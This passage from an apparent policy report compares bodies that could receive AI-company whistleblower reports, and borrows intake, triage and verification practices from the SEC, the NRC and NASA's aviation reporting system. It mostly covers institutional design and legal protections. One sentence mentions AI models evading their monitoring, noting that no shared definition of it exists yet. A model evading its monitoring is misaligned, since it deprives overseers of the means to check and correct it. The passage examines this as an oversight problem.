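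Congress can receive reports on any subject. A committee can subpoena records and witnesses if its majority agrees, and even a single member can use publicity to exert some influence. But Congress can't fine a company or halt a test, and OpenAI's thin replies to Representative Casar show how little a letter from the minority can obtain. LawAI also warns that members of Congress may not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, so a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk to a senator may not get the protection that reporting it to the Attorney General would have provided.

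The Justice Department has the strongest tools for gathering evidence, including search warrants, but it needs to suspect a federal crime before it can use them. An insider who knows of stolen model weights or smuggled chips could report to the department. Releasing a model that failed a safety test, however, isn't in itself a federal crime.

The SEC has the best-established programme for receiving tips. According to Beri and Baker, the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. The SEC's remit is what companies tell investors. This becomes more useful as AI companies sell shares to the public, because they must then describe their risks in formal filings, which employees can compare with what happens inside the company. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, for example, warns of existential risks. But if a company candidly discloses a danger to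 its investors, the SEC has little to enforce, however serious the danger is.

The Commerce Department has two relevant bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation employs people who test frontier models, but the department set it up to work with companies by voluntary agreement and gave it no power to compel or fine them. If it also took reports from those companies' staff, the companies might stop cooperating. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls on AI chips. Beri and Baker suggest a whistleblower programme for those controls, which would help catch smugglers but wouldn't cover dangerous models.

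None of the leading proposals would create a public body to receive reports. S. 1792, for example, would protect reports to existing authorities but wouldn't establish a new one.

### The United Kingdom

British law protects workers who make public-interest reports of certain kinds of wrongdoing, including danger to health and safety. The government's *Whistleblowing: list of prescribed people and bodies* sets out who besides the employer can receive such reports, and tells workers to choose the correct body for their issue. A worker who picks a regulator with no responsibility for the matter may have to meet stricter conditions for protection.

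The list appears to have no entry for the safety of frontier AI models. A version tracked by the site *Blowing the whistle* (2014) had gained a section on cyber by July 2023. An employee of an AI company could also report misuse of personal data to the Information Commissioner or danger at work to the Health and Safety Executive, but a researcher who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon has no obvious body to report to.

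The AI Security Institute is an advisory body, but it seems a natural choice to receive reports because its staff test frontier models. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the government to make the Institute an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards. Adding it to the official list of recipients would be a much smaller change. Employees could then report to experts, but the Institute could only advise ministers or pass a report on, and companies might respond by restricting its access to their models.

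The table sets out what each recipient could do with a warning about a dangerous model in December 2026.

| Recipient | What its mandate covers | Relevant staff | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Duties of general-purpose model providers under the AI Act | 38 in AI safety, 34 in compliance | Demand records, test models, order withdrawal; the Commission can fine |
| California Attorney General | Breaches of SB 53; may receive reports of other catastrophic risks | SB 53 funds none | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
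| California Office of Emergency Services | Safety incidents and summaries of internal risk | A cybersecurity centre | Review and refer |
| New York's new office | Duties under the RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Still to be built | Make rules, enforce some duties |
| Illinois agencies | Whatever each agency already regulates | Varies | Varies |
| Congress | Any subject | Few specialists | Subpoena by majority, publicise, legislate |
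| Justice Department | Federal crimes | Investigators and prosecutors | Search, prosecute |
| SEC | Statements to investors | Financial investigators | Investigate, seek penalties |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing and standards | Model testers | Advise |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research and testing | Model testers | Advise |

Outside Brussels, the people who can test a model and the people who can punish a company work in different buildings.

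### Four designs

A government can have AI whistleblower reports go to a new unit in an existing agency, a new office dedicated to them, an independent body with no enforcement powers, or a committee of the legislature.

**A desk in an existing agency** is usually the quickest option to set up, because the agency already has lawyers, secure systems and a budget. The EU's desk opened about 15 months after the AI Act came into force, with three people reading the reports. A desk inherits its host agency's powers and weaknesses. One under California's Attorney General would be independent of the companies but unfamiliar with neural networks. One at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would understand the technology but be less independent of the companies. Reports also compete with the agency's other work, and the agency's head can cut the desk's staff or funding without closing it.

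**A dedicated office** could hire staff for the task. Beri and Baker propose one that would receive and investigate tips from the whole industry, including anonymous ones sent online or through a lawyer. Half of the whistleblowers in their 30 cases made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report to an outsider, which suggests that people want an external place to report when earlier attempts fail. But all of the cases come from lists of famous whistleblowers, so people who stopped after an internal report are mostly missing. The study also deals with attracting tips rather than processing them, and offers little evidence on whether a separate office would handle them better than a well-run desk.

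A new office would be slow to create and easy to block. California's SB 1047 would have established a Board of Frontier Models, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. His stated objections were mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate, so the veto doesn't show that a new body was unacceptable. Still, when legislators tried again with SB 53, they gave the work to existing offices. A new office would also have to recruit from a very small pool. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues on implementing SB 53, lists one contributor who has since joined California's emergency office, one who has joined Anthropic and one who has joined OpenAI. A regulator that can't match AI companies' pay will lose some of its trained staff to them, and its staff may hesitate to antagonise a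 future employer.

**An independent intake body** can be the safest place for whistleblowers to report under their own names. Several European countries have similar bodies for whistleblowing in general. Koivula and Koch describe Belgium's Federal Ombudsman, which promises never to disclose a whistleblower's identity, and Germany's Federal Office of Justice, which hosts an external reporting office that can forward information to the responsible authorities. A body that neither brings cases nor buys AI models has little reason to favour either side, and it can remove identifying details before it passes a report on.

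A general ombudsman can receive reports but must rely on another body to act on them. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner could take reports, but when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide in 2025, the country hadn't yet designated a body to receive reports about AI. Forwarding a report also takes time and creates another copy of sensitive test results. The ombudsman would need a technical adviser on call just to recognise which reports are urgent.

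**A legislative committee** already exists and doesn't answer to the executive, which matters when the executive is part of the problem. It can also change the law if a report exposes a gap. But its members belong to parties, want publicity and change after elections, and its staff seldom include anyone who can interpret a safety test. If the committee is large, confidential documents may leak. Committees are much better suited to examining a pattern of failures that is already public than to handling an urgent warning that depends on a single frightened source.

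| Design | Expertise | Independence | Secrecy | Power | Speed of creation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk in an existing agency | High only if the host tests models | As good as the host's | Good with a small separate team | The host's powers | Months, once the host has a mandate |
| Dedicated office | Potentially the highest | Good if the law protects its head and budget | Good | Whatever the law grants | Probably years |
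| Independent intake body | Borrowed | Highest | Highest until it forwards the report | None | Months where an ombudsman exists |
| Legislature's committee | Low | Free of the executive, but partisan | Lowest | Subpoena, publicity and legislation | Immediate |

*The ratings are judgements based on how comparable bodies work. No study has compared the four designs for AI.*

Most governments would do best to put a reporting desk inside whichever body can compel the companies, so that reports go through as few steps as possible before reaching someone with the power to act on them. The desk should have its own small staff, a legal duty of confidentiality and technical experts it can call on within a day. If the volume of reports later justifies a dedicated office, the desk can grow into one. The two designs can overlap, as in the SEC's whistleblower office, which is a dedicated office within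 the regulator that acts on its tips.

No federal body both understands frontier models and can compel their developers to cooperate, so a federal reporting channel would have to combine two agencies. Congress could have an office with investigative powers receive the reports and require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lend it testers. The testers wouldn't need to know who had sent a report, and companies would have less reason to see the Center as an informant. California could do much the same by giving its Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services a shared technical team.

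### Whether a recipient is any use without rules to enforce

A sceptic could say that it is too early to choose a recipient. Reporting can end an engineer's career, and it is irresponsible to encourage engineers to take that risk if the official who receives the report has no power to act on it. On this view, a legislature should first decide what AI companies may not do, and the choice of recipient will follow from that, as it did in finance. Ganz and Koch partly agree, since they consider an agency with the power to act on warnings as important as whistleblower protections.

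The objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Companies have duties under the AI Act and SB 53, and will have more in New York from January. Many serious dangers will involve a breach of one of these duties. The objection still applies to dangers that no rule covers, such as a new capability that a company did not anticipate in its framework.

Even then a report can be useful. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, since legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may be too late if they wait. An insider's account of a danger that no rule covers is the evidence they lack, and SB 53 lets the Attorney General send it to the Legislature and the Governor. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that because nobody knows which risks future systems will bring, it is worth building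 the capacity to react before it is needed. They expect that without preparation there will be no clear chain of command for handling a warning, and important information may go unused.

This reply justifies having a recipient, but not misleading people about what it can do. A body that can only pass information on should say so on its reporting page, so that an engineer can decide whether reporting is worth the risk. The recipient also needs the power, independent of any safety rule, to order a company to preserve and hand over the records a credible report describes. Otherwise, a company that learns of a report could let its ordinary deletion schedule erase the evidence. The records let the recipient establish what happened, and companies, legislators or courts can then argue about what should follow.

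### When the government is a customer or an opponent

Governments also have their own interests in these companies, and an official whose colleagues depend on a model may not welcome news that it is unsafe. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) drew attention to the renamed body's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and to announcements that large AI companies would supply models for national security.

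SB 53 makes the problem worse for staff who work on federal contracts. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A state body that receives a report about a dangerous federal project may therefore have no authority over it, and a federal recipient may be part of the agency that commissioned the project.

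A government hostile to an AI company is as bad a recipient of reports as one friendly to it. The European Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 over sexual images from its Grok chatbot, and after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. A report from an American engineer to the Commission's AI Office could be used in a trade dispute. The employer could portray the engineer as an agent of a foreign government, and the Commission could be pressured to drop a sound case in exchange for a concession on another issue.

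Any public body that receives reports will sometimes have a conflict of interest, so the law should protect reports to more than one and let the employee choose. Someone worried about a defence project could then go to a legislative committee, and someone whose company is fighting the federal government could go to a state. This choice offers little protection if the first recipient can pass the report to the agency the employee was avoiding. California's SB 53 allows the state's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services to send employees' reports to the federal government. Before doing so, they must strongly consider risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the law doesn't list the employee's safety among these considerations. A better rule would require the employee's consent before a report goes to any agency that buys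 from the company or is in litigation with it, unless lives are in immediate danger.

Classified work needs a separate arrangement, because an employee can't lawfully give classified test results to regulators in California or Brussels. The recipient has to hold the right clearance and not answer to the officials running the project. It could be an inspector general (the independent watchdog inside a federal agency) or a congressional intelligence committee. Either would need to borrow cleared AI specialists from outside the programme that the complaint is about.

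## Handling a report from receipt to action

A recipient body with every power it needs can still mishandle a good report if its staff leave it unread, give it to someone who can't judge it, or let the employer work out who sent it. The public bodies that take reports about AI have yet to publish results, so the best evidence comes from three older American programmes. The SEC takes tips about securities fraud. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and users of radioactive material, looks into safety complaints, which it calls allegations. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects accounts of hazards and mistakes from pilots and other aviation workers.

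### Three programmes with long records

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the fiscal year ending September 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, but these numbers are a poor measure of the quality of the tips, because an award can come years after the tip and only when the penalties exceed $1 million. The number of tips that led to an investigation would be more useful, but the report doesn't include it. Follow-up may be getting harder. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes the enforcement staff as lean and notes that the SEC has disbanded some units. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC denied all 24 award claims, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter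 of 2026*.

The SEC's cases show how much an insider can help after sending the first tip. In one investigation that was already open, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions between many entities, identified witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas. Someone who knows how an AI company stores its test results could similarly save examiners time.

The NRC handles far fewer reports. It received 261 allegations in 2024, most containing one to three concerns, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Staff substantiated 18% of the concerns about reactors and 39% of those about other users of nuclear material, compared with five-year averages of about 22% and 47%. An unsubstantiated concern isn't necessarily false, because the NRC also closes concerns when it has too little information to decide.

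The NRC also looks for clusters of allegations. Allegations from workers and anonymous sources at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. Inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns with their bosses. At Quad Cities in Illinois, allegations rose from 3 to 11, but inspectors spoke to 179 people and found that staff felt free to speak up. A sudden rise is a good reason to visit a company, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

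ASRS is much bigger, receiving an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025 (AIN, 2025). Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the sender, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They then remove everything that could identify the sender and destroy the original. If the report describes a hazard, they send an alert to whoever can fix it, though NASA can't order anyone to act. In 2023, for example, one alert led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to correct a mismatch between a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports, according to the programme's newsletter, *CALLBACK* (2026).

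Most of these reports aren't whistleblowing, since many reporters describe their own mistakes. The FAA encourages this by waiving fines and licence suspensions for unintentional violations they report to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or people with a violation in the previous five years.

| Programme | Latest volume | Staff | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | About 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 | No figure in its annual report | Awards to 48 people |
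| NRC | 261 allegations in 2024 | No figure in its annual report | 18% of reactor concerns and 39% of materials concerns substantiated |
| ASRS | 8,846 reports in February 2026 | About ten part-time experts, in an older account | 36 alerts that month |

The ASRS staffing figure comes from InvestigateWest, which reported some years ago that the programme's experts reviewed every report within three days but had the resources to fully process only 20%. The programme's director said then that its funding had been flat since 1997. The SEC and the NRC should publish how many people handle their reports, so that anyone designing an AI reporting programme can tell how many staff a given volume of reports requires.

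### Receipt and acknowledgement

Suppose an engineer reports that an AI company's new model failed a test of whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, and that the company then recorded a pass using an easier version of the test. The company plans to release the model in three weeks.

The engineer needs to be able to send this without giving a name and to receive questions afterwards. A secure inbox like the EU AI Office's allows both. The NRC's staff handbook, *Management of Allegations* (2024), describes a simpler method for anonymous callers, who can agree with the official on a code number or phrase to give when they call back.

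NRC staff also explain, in the first conversation if possible, when they might have to reveal the person's identity, for example under a court order or because of an urgent danger. They don't accept anything "off the record", since they have to act on what they learn. Hearing these limits may scare some people away, but it lets people decide whether to report before they share details they can't take back.

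The form should ask which model version the engineer means, when the test ran, where the records are and when the company plans to release the model. It should also ask how many people know about the switch, so that investigators can judge how easily the company could identify the source. It shouldn't invite the engineer to attach the model's answers about biological weapons. The NRC reminds people with security concerns how to send classified material properly, and arranges a different setting if the first is unsuitable.

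At this stage, the body receiving a report shouldn't consider whether the company broke a rule. The NRC has no minimum threshold for accepting a concern about an activity it regulates, and Hawkins (2025), an NRC allegation coordinator, notes that the concern doesn't have to involve a potential violation. An AI body needs this policy even more, because engineers will often report dangers that no rule yet covers.

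The EU Whistleblower Directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within 7 days and give substantive feedback within 3 months, as Ganz and Koch note. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally takes up to 30 days to acknowledge a report, but its letter restates each concern, so the reporter can correct a misunderstanding before anyone investigates the wrong thing. An AI body could send a letter like the NRC's within the EU's 7-day deadline. Even 7 days is too long for an engineer whose report will lose much of its value once the company releases the model, so someone should read every report on the day it arrives, at least to check whether it mentions a release date.

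### Triage

At the NRC, the employee who receives an allegation forwards it to a coordinator within five days. The coordinator files it under a number instead of a name and calls a review board, which normally meets within 30 days after the allegation arrives. A senior manager chairs the board, and an investigator and a lawyer advise it if someone may have broken rules deliberately. The board decides how serious each concern is, who will check it and by when. If the danger is urgent, managers can act before the board meets.

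An AI body may receive too many reports to give each one a board meeting, so it would need a first screen. Suppose it receives 500 reports a year, of which 50 are well founded, and the first reader passes on 80% of the well-founded reports and 20% of the unfounded ones. Investigators then get 130 reports, of which 40 are well founded, and the reader wrongly turns away 10 well-founded ones. If each check takes 40 hours, the investigations take 5,200 hours a year, or about three full-time people working 1,750 hours each.

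| First screen | Founded reports passed on | Unfounded reports passed on | Founded reports missed | Hours of checking | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, passes 80% of founded and 20% of unfounded | 40 | 90 | 10 | 5,200 | 3.0 |
| Better reader, 90% and 10% | 45 | 45 | 5 | 3,600 | 2.1 |
| Worse reader, 60% and 30% | 30 | 135 | 20 | 6,600 | 3.8 |
| Two readers, either can pass a report | 48 | 162 | 2 | 8,400 | 4.8 |
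| Two readers, both must agree | 32 | 18 | 18 | 2,000 | 1.1 |
| No screen | 50 | 450 | 0 | 20,000 | 11.4 |

*Illustrative figures. Each of the two readers is as good as the single reader in the first row, and their mistakes are independent. Real readers would tend to misjudge the same difficult reports, so a second reader would change the results less.*

The better reader halves the number of missed reports and saves 1,600 hours of checking. Reading 500 reports at two hours each takes only 1,000 hours, so a body with one good AI specialist should probably have that person read reports as they arrive, a job many organisations would give to a junior employee.

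The two rows with a pair of readers differ only in the rule for passing a report on. The readers miss 2 well-founded reports when either can pass one on, and 18 when both must agree. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a missed report could do. Requiring both readers to agree is fine for a report about an expense claim. For one about a model that might help someone build a weapon, avoiding a miss is worth 40 wasted hours, so either reader should be able to send it on.

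Having too few investigators can leave more well-founded reports unchecked than a mediocre screen does. With two investigators instead of three, the body in the first row would finish about 87 checks a year and leave 43 reports waiting. If the investigators worked in order of arrival, about 13 of the waiting reports would be well founded, compared with the 10 well-founded reports that the reader turned away. Beri and Baker argue that processing tips effectively attracts future ones, so a backlog may also reduce the number of reports the body receives later.

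Assuming that one report in ten is well founded is pessimistic compared with the NRC's 22% for reactor concerns. At that rate, the same screen would pass on 166 reports, more than half of them well founded. The SEC's experience suggests the share could also be lower than one in ten, because a couple of determined people can greatly increase the number of reports, and language models have made plausible ones easy to write. Staff can group messages that appear to come from one sender and read them together, while still checking each new batch for new information.

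A body also can't tell which well-founded reports it has rejected. In the first row, the reader rejects 370 reports, including the 10 well-founded ones. Fully checking a random tenth of the rejects would take 1,480 hours and turn up one well-founded report on average. It would take less time to tell people why the reader rejected their report and let them answer.

### Checking a claim the company can hide

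The quickest way to check the engineer's report is to ask the company to investigate it. The NRC does this whenever it reasonably can, because the company has the equipment and records and is responsible for safety. But POGO, a watchdog group, complained in a letter to the NRC that a company investigating its own management has a conflict of interest. POGO said it knew of companies that had suppressed the results.

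The NRC's current rules answer part of this complaint. Except when the danger is urgent, staff generally don't ask the company if:

- the question would reveal the source, unless the source accepts that risk;
- the company could use what it learns to obstruct an investigation;
- the allegation concerns the senior managers who would receive the question;
- the information came from another agency that objects to sharing it.

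When NRC staff do ask, they expect the company to explain how it chose its reviewers, how many people it interviewed and what it asked them. They then check part of the answer independently. Applying these rules takes no nuclear expertise, and an AI body could adopt them almost word for word. In the engineer's case, the rules would prevent the body from asking the company, because the research leaders who would answer may have approved the easier test.

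The examiners therefore have to look for themselves, and the evidence is on the company's computers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, find that verifying rules on AI is largely a matter of identifying which models, data and code someone used, so that others can test them. They wrote about governments checking on each other, but an examiner at an AI company faces the same difficulty. A log that records a pass is useful only if it is complete, comes from the right test, and covers the model the company will release. The examiner can check the last point by watching the company compute a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, for both the tested model and the one due for release. If the hashes match, the company tested the model it is about to release.

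Baker and colleagues also describe technical aids, such as AI chips with security features and devices that record the traffic between chips, but much of this technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it. They consider whistleblowing and staff interviews more ready to use, though people can lie. For now, an examiner who doubts a log will mostly have to interview the people who ran the test one at a time and compare their accounts.

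Delay is a bigger problem when investigating an AI model than a nuclear plant. A reactor will usually still be there in six months, but an AI company can retrain a model or add a filter within weeks. If the examiners test the current version in three months and it refuses to help with biological weapons, they have learned little about the version that failed. They also need to run the test more than once, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time.

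An order to preserve the old version would help, but it would also warn the company that somebody has talked. A standing rule could instead require every developer to keep each version it tests for dangerous capabilities, with the full logs, for a year. Examiners could then collect them without alerting the company beforehand. Storage would cost money, and the company would have to protect more copies of its weights from theft, but it could keep these copies encrypted and offline.

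### Experts, secrets and dangerous details

The examiners may need an outside specialist to say whether the easier test was a reasonable substitute. Many of the people who could answer have worked for an AI company, hope to work for one, own shares in one or depend on one for research funding. A specialist with ties to the engineer's company may be too lenient, while one with ties to a competitor may be too harsh and may also learn something useful to the competitor.

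Excluding every specialist with a tie to an AI company could leave nobody competent to consult. The body can instead ask specialists to declare shares, job offers, funding and close friendships, then consult two with ties to different companies. It should show them both versions of the test but withhold the engineer's account, so that they can compare the versions without knowing that anyone complained, although a good specialist may recognise whose test it is.

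Trade secrets need similar care. Examiners can run tests on the company's own machines and take away the results but not the model weights. The case file then contains less worth stealing, and the company has less reason to call the examination a threat to its business.

Some of the evidence is itself dangerous. If the model gave useful instructions for making a pathogen, every copy of its answers is a risk, including the copy in the regulator's files. Examiners could keep those answers in a separate store that only a few people can open, and describe them in general terms everywhere else.

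The NRC sorts security concerns into three levels of sensitivity, assuming each concern is true, to decide how much it can tell the person who reported it. At the most sensitive level, its final letter repeats the concern but gives no details of what staff did or found. At the two lower levels, it can say more in conversation if the person still works in the plant's security force and normally has access to such information. An AI body could treat current safety staff the same way, since the engineer has already seen the answers and is well placed to notice if the examiners misunderstood them.

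The reporter's identity needs protecting at every stage. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*, its review boards generally don't use reporters' names. Inspectors write up their findings without mentioning that an allegation prompted the visit, and they need a senior official's approval to tell the company about the allegation. This works well for the NRC partly because its inspectors visit plants anyway. A body that inspects AI companies would also need to make routine visits, because otherwise each visit would reveal that someone had made a report.

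### Reaching a verdict without agreed standards

An NRC inspector can often compare what happened with a licence condition or a written procedure. An AI examiner could sometimes do the same. If the company's published safety framework names the original test, switching to an easier one is probably a breach. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", the examiner has to decide whether the easier test was appropriate, and specialists may disagree.

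The examiner should therefore record separately whether the company switched the tests, whether the switch broke a rule, and whether it made the model more dangerous to release. A single label such as "unsubstantiated" would not distinguish an engineer who was wrong from one who was right about something no rule forbids. The NRC already does a little of this. When a reporter has the facts right but staff find no safety problem or violation, its final letter acknowledges the facts and explains the conclusion.

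Other parts of the older programmes also depend on agreed standards. ASRS analysts can code thousands of reports a month because people in aviation mean roughly the same thing by a runway incursion or an altitude deviation. AI companies have no comparable shared definition of a model evading its monitoring, so an AI body would have to write one, and revise it as models changed, before it could count such events reliably. The FAA's waiver depends on officials being able to tell an unintentional violation from a deliberate one. That is easier when a pilot knew the assigned altitude than when an engineer had to guess what counted as adequate containment. The SEC's programme relies on a large body of securities law and on penalties that a court can calculate. An AI version of it would work better for clear duties, such as reporting incidents, than for judgements about whether a capability is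 dangerous.

The procedures for accepting reports, protecting names, checking a company's answers and noticing clusters don't have this weakness. A new body can adopt them immediately and improve its technical standards as cases arrive. Each disagreement between specialists over a case identifies a question the standards need to settle.

### Action and feedback

In the engineer's case, the most useful action is for the body to ask the company, before the release date, to rerun the original test on the version it plans to release, with an examiner watching. If the model passes, the company has lost only a few days. If it fails or the company refuses, the body can use whatever power it has to delay the release or make the company reduce the risk.

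Before the NRC grants a licence, its staff assess the safety significance of any open allegations and recommend whether to wait. They aim to do this at least 30 working days before the company is ready. AI companies don't need a licence to release a model, but a regulator that knew their planned release dates could assess open reports before each release in the same way.

The reporter should then learn what happened. The NRC aims to finish simple cases within six months and updates the reporter if it needs longer. If the reporter objects to the result, the review board meets again, and staff normally reply within 30 days. Telling reporters the result and hearing their objections is also the easiest way to guard against the misses in the triage example, because the person who knows the most about the problem can explain what the readers overlooked.

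| Step | EU Directive | NRC | Proposal for an urgent AI report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | 7 days | Normally within 30 days | 1 working day |
| Decide who will check it | No fixed deadline | Normally within 30 days, sooner if urgent | 2 working days |
| Tell the reporter what the body did or found | 3 months | 6 months for simple cases, as a goal | Before the planned release |
| Answer the reporter's objections | No fixed deadline | Normally within 30 days | 1 week |

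A body that can't meet the deadlines in the last column for every report should reserve them for reports tied to a specific date and use the EU's deadlines for the rest. Three months is enough to check most claims about record-keeping or a missing policy, provided the records still exist.

The NRC's statistics page lists monthly counts of allegations received, open and substantiated. It omits most of the smaller companies that handle nuclear material, because in a small workforce even a count can help an employer identify the reporter. Safety teams at AI companies are often small too, so an AI body should publish totals for the industry and be careful with figures for a single company.

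Other companies may also need to hear about the danger. ASRS exists because of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

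If the engineer's report shows that changing one setting makes a widely used test easy to pass, the body should warn other developers who may be relying on the test, without naming the company or describing how to exploit the weakness. The body can't destroy the original report as NASA does, because it may need the evidence in court. It can still write the warning as a separate document that contains nothing only the engineer could have known, and ask the engineer to read it before it goes out.

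## Protecting and paying people who report

Investigators can keep a name out of a case file, but an employer with a small safety team may still guess who reported. What happens to that person then depends on employment law, the terms of their pay and, for many foreign staff, immigration law. An engineer deciding whether to report will probably look at what happened to earlier whistleblowers.

### Thirty whistleblowers

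Beri and Baker studied what makes people report and what puts them off. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers since 1970, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. They usually spent one and a half to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work. When they couldn't settle a fact, they gave a range. For example, they found retaliation in 17 cases and couldn't rule it out in another three, which gives a range of 57–67%.

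| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to the whistleblower's career | 17–30% |
| A moral motive | At least 87% |
| A grudge | At least 33% |
| A financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Fear of retaliation as a deterrent | 43–83% |
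| Doubt that anyone would act as a deterrent | 40–83% |

The figure for moral motives may be too high, because whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as altruistic. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case. Many of the whistleblowers also had more than one motive.

The share of people with a financial motive, 27%, is a poor guide to how people would respond to awards, because only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them. Money may have been the only motive in one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. Four people sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it.

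The sample consists of people who became famous and whose reports eventually succeeded. A list of notable whistleblowers rarely includes someone whose anonymous tip led to a quiet settlement, so 13% is almost certainly too low for whistleblowers in general. The effect on the retaliation figure is harder to predict. Leaving out employees whose managers quickly fixed the problem they reported makes retaliation look too common, but leaving out people whose employers silenced them before anyone else heard makes it look too rare.

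The sample is also small. Even if the 30 had been typical of all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%. 43% of the cases come from government, including many from intelligence agencies, where an employer can threaten prosecution as well as dismissal.

### Other estimates of retaliation

Broader studies disagree widely about how often whistleblowers face retaliation. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied American corporate fraud and found that 82% of the named employees who exposed a fraud said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. These cases were also public and serious.

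Surveys of ordinary employees include small complaints that never reach the press. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, has asked workers who reported misconduct whether they suffered retaliation. In the United States, 21% said yes in 2013 and 79% in 2020. The true rate is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled in seven years, so the result probably depends heavily on the question's wording and what people count as retaliation.

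In a smaller study, Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had reported pharmaceutical companies. Thirteen of them described stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia, according to Beri and Baker. All 26 had brought lawsuits that could earn them 15–25% of the money recovered, but the motives they mentioned most were integrity, justice and altruism.

None of these figures can be applied directly to AI companies. Retaliation seems to be common after a serious, public accusation, and how often it follows a routine internal report is unknown, so it isn't irrational for an engineer to expect retaliation.

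### Silencing contracts and forced arbitration

A ban on retaliation does little for someone who believes they have signed away the right to speak. Under S. 1792, a U.S. Senate bill, no contract could waive the rights the bill creates. A company could still ask staff to sign a sweeping nondisclosure agreement, but couldn't enforce it against a protected report.

Making a silencing agreement unenforceable helps only if employees know it is unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that broad agreements discourage people from reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know that. For reports about securities, the SEC has a better rule. Rule 21F-17, which OpenAI insiders invoked in 2024, makes it an offence to impose a silencing agreement, whether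 or not it silences anyone. One case in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty.

California has partly copied this approach. Under SB 53's whistleblower section, as published by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The company breaks the law when the employee signs, even if it never sues to enforce the contract. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a similar ban to S. 1792 that would cover any agreement an employee could reasonably read as restricting such reports. Congress could also require companies to write to everyone who has already signed such an agreement, since former employees won't otherwise learn that the old terms are void.

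Arbitration clauses also limit what whistleblowers can do. An employee who signs one agrees to take disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. The hearing is usually confidential, so colleagues with similar complaints may never learn of it. S. 1792 would let whistleblowers go to court despite such a clause and would entitle them to a jury there. SB 53's whistleblower section has no equivalent, and California would have trouble adding one. The Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws that single out arbitration agreements, so only Congress can reliably solve this problem. In 2023, a federal appeals court blocked California's attempt to stop employers from requiring these agreements.

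### Proving why someone lost their job

Suppose the engineer who reported the switched biological-weapons test loses their job six weeks later. The company blames missed deadlines, and the engineer did miss some. Under the approach the Supreme Court set out in 1973 for discrimination cases, the company only has to state a legitimate reason. The engineer must then prove that this reason is a pretext, which is hard when it is partly true.

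The contributing-factor test is much easier to meet. The engineer must show that the report more likely than not played some part in the dismissal, even if the deadlines played a bigger one. A manager's email complaining about the report might be enough. The company then has to show, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. This is a considerably higher standard than "more likely than not".

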